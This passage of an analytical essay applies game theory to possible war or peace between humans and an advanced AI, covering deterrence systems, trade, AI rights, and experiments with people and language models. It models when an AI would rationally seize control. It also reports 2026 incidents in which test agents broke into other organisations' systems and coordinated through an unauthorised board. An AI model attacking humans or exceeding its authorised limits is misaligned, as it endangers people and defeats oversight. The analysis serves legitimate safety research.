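Humans could instead make victory worth less to an AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI seized control. They compare it to Russia's "Dead Hand", which could reportedly launch nuclear weapons automatically if the country's leaders were dead. They argue that losing the most advanced chips might hurt an AI badly but humans only modestly, because most ordinary computing uses other hardware. This difference would shrink as people came to depend on AI, and a successful policy of trade would encourage that dependence.

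The system would not have to be perfectly reliable. With Salib and Goldstein's war payoffs, a 40 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to make attacking a peaceful opponent unprofitable. In the combined condition for compromise, the threat lowers w, the AI's income after victory. For an AI with a discount factor of 0.999, a shutdown risk of 0.1 per cent a round and the other values from the earlier example (g = 0.6, v = 0.5, w = 1 and K = 20), compromise is worth 300 and attacking is worth 480. If a defeated humanity had an even chance of destroying everything the AI wanted, attacking would be worth only 230.

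However, the damage must last. If a patient AI could rebuild the chip factories in 100 rounds, even a system certain to work would lower the value of attacking only from 480 to about 430.

Accidents are a more serious problem. The system would keep the peace if it never misfired. But suppose it has a one-in-1,000 chance per round of going off by mistake and leaving a peaceful AI with nothing. Compromise is then worth only 200 to the AI, less than the 230 it would get by attacking, so the AI has a reason to start a war.

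An automatic trigger might go off by accident if it mistook a widespread power cut or a cyberattack by another country for an AI takeover. If people kept the final decision, an AI might capture or deceive them before they could act. Humans would also have to tell the AI enough about the system to deter it, without revealing how to disable it.

Salib and Goldstein also discuss a global off-switch, which they think could deter an AI even if it worked only some of the time. But humans could also use an off-switch to attack a peaceful AI. Humans would have less reason to destroy chip factories before losing a war, so a peaceful AI should find that threat less alarming.

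### What humans could sell to a stronger AI

Trade gives an AI a reason to keep the peace only while humans have something to sell. Humans could sell land, power stations and other resources, but the AI would eventually have bought all it wanted. After that, peace would depend on the value of human labour.

People may remain better than AI at some tasks for longer than expected. Salib and Goldstein mention delicate manual work and tasks with little training data. They also speculate that an AI trained on human writing might prefer that people do some things. But they expect AI eventually to surpass people at every economically valuable task.

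Trade can continue even then because of comparative advantage, which depends on what each side gives up to do a task. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. Suppose that it has one machine and that each side can do the following in a day:

| Daily output | Person | AI on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Racks of computers serviced** | 2 | 10 |
| **New primes found** | 1 | 1,000 |

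The AI is better at both tasks. But if it spent a fifth of its day servicing two racks, it would find 200 fewer primes, while a person who did the same work would find only one fewer. Suppose the person services the racks in exchange for a vaccine design, which takes the AI a twentieth of a day, long enough to find 50 primes. The AI then finds 150 more primes than if it had serviced the racks itself, and the person gets a vaccine.

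Salib and Goldstein argue that a more capable AI may value human help even more, because its time is worth more. In the example, this is true if the AI gets better at finding primes. If it became ten times better, it would give up 2,000 primes to service two racks. If it instead became ten times better at servicing racks, it would give up only 20. That is less than the 50 it would give up to design the vaccine, so it would service the racks itself.

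They also recognise that the argument fails if people use up the resource the AI is most short of. An AI with too few chips can hire people and pay them in food or energy. An AI short of energy would rather do the work itself and "let humans starve in the dark". They reply that a powerful AI might relieve the shortage by building fusion reactors, after which chips could become the scarcer resource. That is possible, but humans would have to survive until the reactors worked.

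Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that wages cover the cost of living. Suppose the land and energy that keep one person alive for a day could instead power the AI's machine for 0.3 of a day, while the person's work that day saves the machine only 0.2 of a day. If the person owns the land, both sides still gain from trade compared with having no contact. But the AI would gain more by taking the land and servicing its own racks.

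Salib and Goldstein stress that war destroys the gains from trade by killing the workers. A victor that forced the survivors to work for it would lose less. Even if human labour is worth more than it costs to keep people alive, an AI would weigh the benefits of peace against what it could do with everything else humans own.

### When victory is nearly certain

According to Salib and Goldstein, rights would give an AI a reason to cooperate unless it were extremely powerful. To explain how rights could increase the danger, they describe an AI that no longer has much to lose by attacking humans and no longer gains from trade with them.

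The combined condition shows that a weaker AI could also prefer war. Suppose a completely secure peace gives an AI 0.6 a round, which is worth 600 at a discount factor of 0.999. An attack has a 90 per cent chance of success, reduces the AI's total payoff by 100 and gives it 1 a round if it wins. Attacking is worth 800, so the AI attacks even though it gains from peace, would suffer heavy losses in a war and has a one-in-ten chance of losing everything.

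Redwood Research supports bargaining with weaker AI systems, but says that a powerful AI that always wants more resources would ignore an ordinary offer and try to take over. To dissuade it, humans might have to offer it a substantial share of control over the future, and an even larger share if it doubted that they would keep their promise.

As an AI approaches overwhelming strength, its chance of success (v) approaches 1 and its losses from attacking (K) approach 0. Its risk of being shut down (h) also approaches 0, so it no longer needs to attack in self-defence. The combined condition then reduces to g ≥ w, so the AI must gain at least as much in each round of peace as it would in each round after victory.

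Suppose all existing resources would give the AI an income of 1 a round. Humans use a share u of them, trade with humans adds t to the AI's income, and a war would permanently destroy a share d. The AI then gets 1 − u + t from peace and 1 − d after victory, so it prefers peace only if

t + d ≥ u.

The value humans add through trade (t) plus the value a war would permanently destroy (d) must at least equal what humans use. If human labour adds little and the AI can win without lasting damage, t and d are both close to 0, and the condition fails for any significant human share. Stronger legal protection for the AI can't help, because the AI is already safe from humans.

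If humans use very little, the AI also has little to gain from attacking them. Suppose they use 0.01 per cent of all resources and contribute nothing. With a discount factor of 0.999, taking their share for ever would be worth only a tenth of one round's income, so even a very small loss from attacking would deter the AI. But if its discount factor were 0.999999, their share would be worth 100 rounds of income.

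A sufficiently strong AI could avoid most costs of that size, because it would need few weapons and would not have to fear retaliation. But it would still bear any cost that came from its own values, such as the aversion to harming people that Saklakov includes in K. That aversion would restrain even an AI that was certain to win, if it outweighed the value the AI placed on everything humans had left.

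## How people and language models play these games

Economists have run repeated prisoner's dilemmas in the laboratory since the 1970s. People play for money, and after each round the game continues with a probability the players know, which serves as the discount factor. Researchers call the two moves "cooperate" and "defect" rather than "hold off" and "attack". In most recent experiments each person plays a series of games against different opponents, so researchers can see both how newcomers behave and what they learn.

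### How well the thresholds predict cooperation

Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pooled data from 15 studies, covering 2,415 people and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a game.

| Theoretical condition | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peace is not an equilibrium** | 34% | 14% | 17% |
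| **Peace is an equilibrium** | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| **Peace is not risk-dominant** | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| **Peace is risk-dominant** | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The thresholds predict when cooperation will fail better than when it will succeed. Once people have some experience, only about one in six cooperates when peace isn't an equilibrium. But about half still defect when peace is an equilibrium, and more than a third defect even when it is risk-dominant. Dal Bó and Fréchette find high rates of cooperation only where peace is risk-dominant by a wide margin.

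The harm an attack does to a peaceful player makes a large difference to how often people cooperate. Two of the experiments had a discount factor of 0.875, well above the first threshold and above the second. In one, a cooperator whose opponent defected lost a third of what a player gained from a round of peace rather than mutual defection. In the other, the loss was 3.5 times that gain, and the temptation to defect was slightly greater. In the seventh game, 86 per cent of people cooperated at first when the loss was small, and only about a third did when it was large. An attack that permanently disabled its victim would do far more harm than defection did in either experiment.

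The survey also estimates an equation that predicts first-round cooperation from the payoffs and the discount factor. The predictions below come from applying this equation to Salib and Goldstein's payoffs and are not in the survey.

| Discount factor (δ) | Predicted cooperation in a first game | Predicted cooperation in a fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 64% |
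| 0.9 | 58% | 75% |

Experienced players respond strongly to the prospect of further rounds, but beginners respond much less. Raising the discount factor from 0 to 0.9 increases cooperation by 65 percentage points in players' fifteenth game, but by only 16 in their first. This is a problem for the theory, because humans and a capable AI would be playing their first game of this kind and might not get another.

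People could gain some of the missing experience by dealing with weaker AI systems. In the pooled data, people were 12 percentage points more likely to open peacefully if their previous opponent had done so, even though they were usually facing someone new. A good record with earlier systems might therefore make people more willing to trust a later one, whether or not it deserved that trust.

People who punish defection don't always do it as harshly as grim trigger requires. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that permanent defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat account for most behaviour. Tit-for-tat opens peacefully and then copies the opponent's last move, so unlike grim trigger it lets peace resume after an attack. In one experiment with a discount factor of 0.9, where players specified their strategies in advance, 39 per cent chose tit-for-tat, 17 per cent grim trigger and 14 per cent permanent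 defection.

### People playing against an AI

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) recruited 234 people at two British universities for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Of these, 180 played against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, knowing that their opponent was an AI, and the other 54 played against each other. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. Each of the seven games had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round. With these payoffs, peace is an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 0.35 and risk-dominant if it is at least 0.65.

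| Opponent and messages | How often people cooperated | Rounds in which both sides cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| **AI, no messages** | 49% | 45% |
| **AI, messages before the first round** | 84% | 81% |
| **AI, messages before every round** | 85% | 83% |
| **Human, messages before every round** | about 77% | 69% |

In games without messages, people seem to have treated the AI much as they would have treated a person. Anwar and Georgalos ran none of these games between humans, but the survey's equation predicts that 56 or 57 per cent of people would open peacefully against another person with these payoffs. Between 50 and 65 per cent opened peacefully against the AI, depending on the game.

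A single conversation before the first round raised cooperation by 35 percentage points. Further conversations added almost nothing, probably because the AI was already peaceful. It opened peacefully in about nine out of ten games or more, regardless of the messaging rules. It rarely defected first, and when peace broke down, the human was nearly always responsible.

Messages also changed how people planned to respond to defection. In games without messages, about 40 per cent of people defected throughout, and grim trigger was the other main strategy. Grim trigger fitted 56 per cent of people who could talk only before the first round, but about 12 per cent of those who could talk before every round. In that last group, 40 per cent appeared to cooperate unconditionally. Anwar and Georgalos caution that these strategies are hard to tell apart when cooperation is so common, because people who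 never face a defection don't show how they would respond to one.

People almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when the other side defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. A rational opponent would plan for that rate rather than for the guaranteed punishment of grim trigger.

The experiment supports Fearon's view that talking can help two sides reach a peace that is already an equilibrium. It doesn't show that talking would restrain an AI with more to gain from victory than from peace, because GPT-5.2 had nothing of its own to gain by deceiving anyone.

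### Language models in repeated games

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, had language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against 240 established strategies. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are Salib and Goldstein's payoffs divided by 1,000. Some games lasted a known 50 rounds, while others had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. The models did at least as well as leading strategies such as tit-for-tat. They tended to open peacefully and retaliate when attacked, and they sometimes forgave.

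The same paper's comparison with humans is much weaker. It involved only ten people, and the paper contradicts itself about the result. According to the introduction, the models adapted more slowly than humans when an opponent changed strategy, but in the results table the models recovered in 3.7 rounds and humans in 5.4.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that, with the same payoffs, language models cooperated 89 to 95 per cent of the time over 15 rounds. The models could exchange messages and didn't know when the game would end. Peace can be an equilibrium in such a game, so this behaviour is consistent with standard theory, but the models may also have cooperated just because they usually do.

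Some experiments change the chance of another round to see how players respond. According to Anwar and Georgalos, earlier researchers found that GPT-4 did not respond to such changes and was slow to forgive even a single defection. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied the continuation probability from 0.70 to 0.95 in a repeated trust game. Most models scored best at about 0.925, or 13 rounds on average. Games longer than that helped some models and hurt others, rather than steadily encouraging cooperation.

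*Coopshift* (2026) gave models the same record of past play and asked for one further decision. Some prompts said this round was the last. Others said that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round, that the model's actions would be visible later, and that it should maximise its long-run points. On average, the prompts about a continuing game increased restraint in a game about sharing a common resource, but made models less cooperative in the traveller's dilemma, where two players do well if both make high claims but each can gain by slightly undercutting the other. The effect also varied between versions of the models. Stating a discount factor in a prompt therefore doesn't reliably have the effect that the discount factor has in the equations.

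An attack doesn't end the relationship in any of these games. The game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closest to the terminal-attack model, because it stops as soon as any player attacks. When the models weren't told how long the game would last, their written reasoning included arguments both for striking first as a precaution and for keeping the peace. When they were told which round was the last, every game ended in conflict, as backward induction predicts.

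Letting the models exchange public messages made mutual first strikes less common. In most of the remaining wars, one player attacked while another held off, so the messages left some victims with the payoff S instead of P. Reassuring an opponent can help a side that is about to attack as well as one that wants peace.

### Safety scenarios played once

Unlike the repeated games, which use abstract points, *GT-HarmBench* describes dangerous situations in words, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. It contains 1,535 scenarios based on a published catalogue of AI risks, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of chicken and 317 stag hunts. Fifteen models each played both sides of every scenario once. The table shows how often some of them reached the best joint outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, this is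 mutual peace, though some chicken scenarios count one side giving way as equally good.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| **Average of all 15 models** | 47% | 57% | 77% |

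If the models were maximizing only their own side's payoffs, the first column would be all zeros. The second column should be higher than the first, since peace is an equilibrium of the stag hunt. It is much higher for Gemini, but Claude and GPT-5.2 both did worse in stag hunts than in prisoner's dilemmas. So raising R above T, as trade and economic integration are meant to do, might not make every model more peaceful. But the stories also differ from game to game, so the payoffs may not be the only cause of the difference.

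Results in chicken fit the theory better. Even models that usually attacked in prisoner's dilemmas mostly avoided mutual attack there.

Much of the restraint depended on the stories. When the researchers removed them and showed the models only the payoffs of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, the models chose the equilibrium move, attack, about 91 per cent of the time. Adding numbers to the stories also made the models play more selfishly on average, although several hardly changed. This suggests many models recognise the textbook game and give the textbook answer. Their behaviour in a real conflict might depend on whether they saw it as a game to win or as a situation where people could be hurt.

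The researchers also tested remedies by adding a paragraph to the prompt about, for example, a contract or a trusted mediator. The mediator, who gave each side a private recommendation, raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, while contracts raised it by only 3. In chicken, contracts increased mutual attacks from 6 to 38 per cent, and non-binding messages increased them to 26 per cent, because models that expected the other side to give way often attacked. These contracts were a few lines in a prompt that no court could enforce, so they are a poor test of Salib and Goldstein's proposal. But they illustrate the danger in chicken of convincing an opponent that you will yield.

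### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied play under the threat of mutual destruction at greater length. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear leaders in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side knew this was an accident.

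| Share of each model's games in which it | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **Reached all-out nuclear war** | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made an opponent comply, and conflict escalated faster when both sides' threats were highly credible.

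This is a bad sign for deterrence that relies on one side giving way because mutual attack would be worse. But Payne's scoring left little room for compromise. Every game had a winner, because if neither side won outright, the side that was ahead at the end won. The scenarios also gave one of the two states a leader who was inclined to take risks. A model trying to win such a contest has less reason to settle than a state that would suffer the damage.

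GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear strike on the last turn. An accident turned the strike into all-out war. This looks more like the models of reputation, in which a player keeps the peace until the end is near, than like backward induction. Payne notes that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain all of the change.

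Models chose nuclear escalation much less often when they made single decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as advisers to a nuclear-armed state in 76 crises. The models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nuclear strikes were rare. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended them most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 per cent.

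Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers matched in only 43 per cent of cases. An opponent that might answer differently when asked again is like Schelling's players, who each have some risk of launching an attack that nobody intended. Humans would have to test the model repeatedly to learn how large that risk was.

GPT-5.2's behaviour varied greatly with the setting. It opened peacefully in nearly all its repeated games with people, and reached the best joint outcome in 91 per cent of the chicken scenarios. But it used nuclear weapons in almost two-thirds of Payne's crises.

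People may also respond less to the danger of ruin than models of conflict assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 172 pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Races lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Unsafe choices brought higher payoffs and faster progress, but each one raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. Players who always chose the unsafe option reached the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

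The researchers expected less unsafe play at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference. Players were more likely to take risks after their opponent had, and players who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. If governments and developers behaved the same way, making a war somewhat more certain to ruin the attacker might deter them less than the formulas suggest, particularly if they believed they were falling behind.

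### What was at stake in the experiments

The people who played against GPT-5.2 earned about £15 each, including £5 for turning up. After a betrayal, they moved on to another game against a fresh copy of the AI with no memory of the last one. The models played for points in a prompt, and losing a simulated nuclear war had no consequences for them outside it. So no experiment let a player permanently remove a real opponent, or tested an AI strong enough to try. The fictional scenarios in which Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 that it would be replaced are closer to the motive in Saklakov's model, because the supposed threat was to Claude itself.

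Models may also behave differently when they know that they are taking a test. *GT-HarmBench* used another model to search the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they suspected a test, and found such signs in an average of 0.34 per cent of samples. This suggests that models rarely took its stories for tests, but the search could only catch suspicions that a model had written down. The result is also weak evidence about the plain prisoner's dilemma, which appears in many of the textbooks and articles that models learn from.

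### Real incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack after communicating through an unauthorised message board. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026), and later shelved the release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to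 *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed to want mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. On that reading, the attack was not confrontation in the sense used here, because the agents weren't trying to permanently disable Hugging Face, OpenAI or anyone else. The attack is still relevant to the assumptions of the game-theory models. Supposedly isolated agents managed to coordinate, which partly supports treating many copies of an AI as one player, although about 500 of them did not join in. Both sides also made moves that fell between attacking and holding off. The agents broke in without trying to destroy their target, and OpenAI took reversible steps by pausing training and withholding a model.
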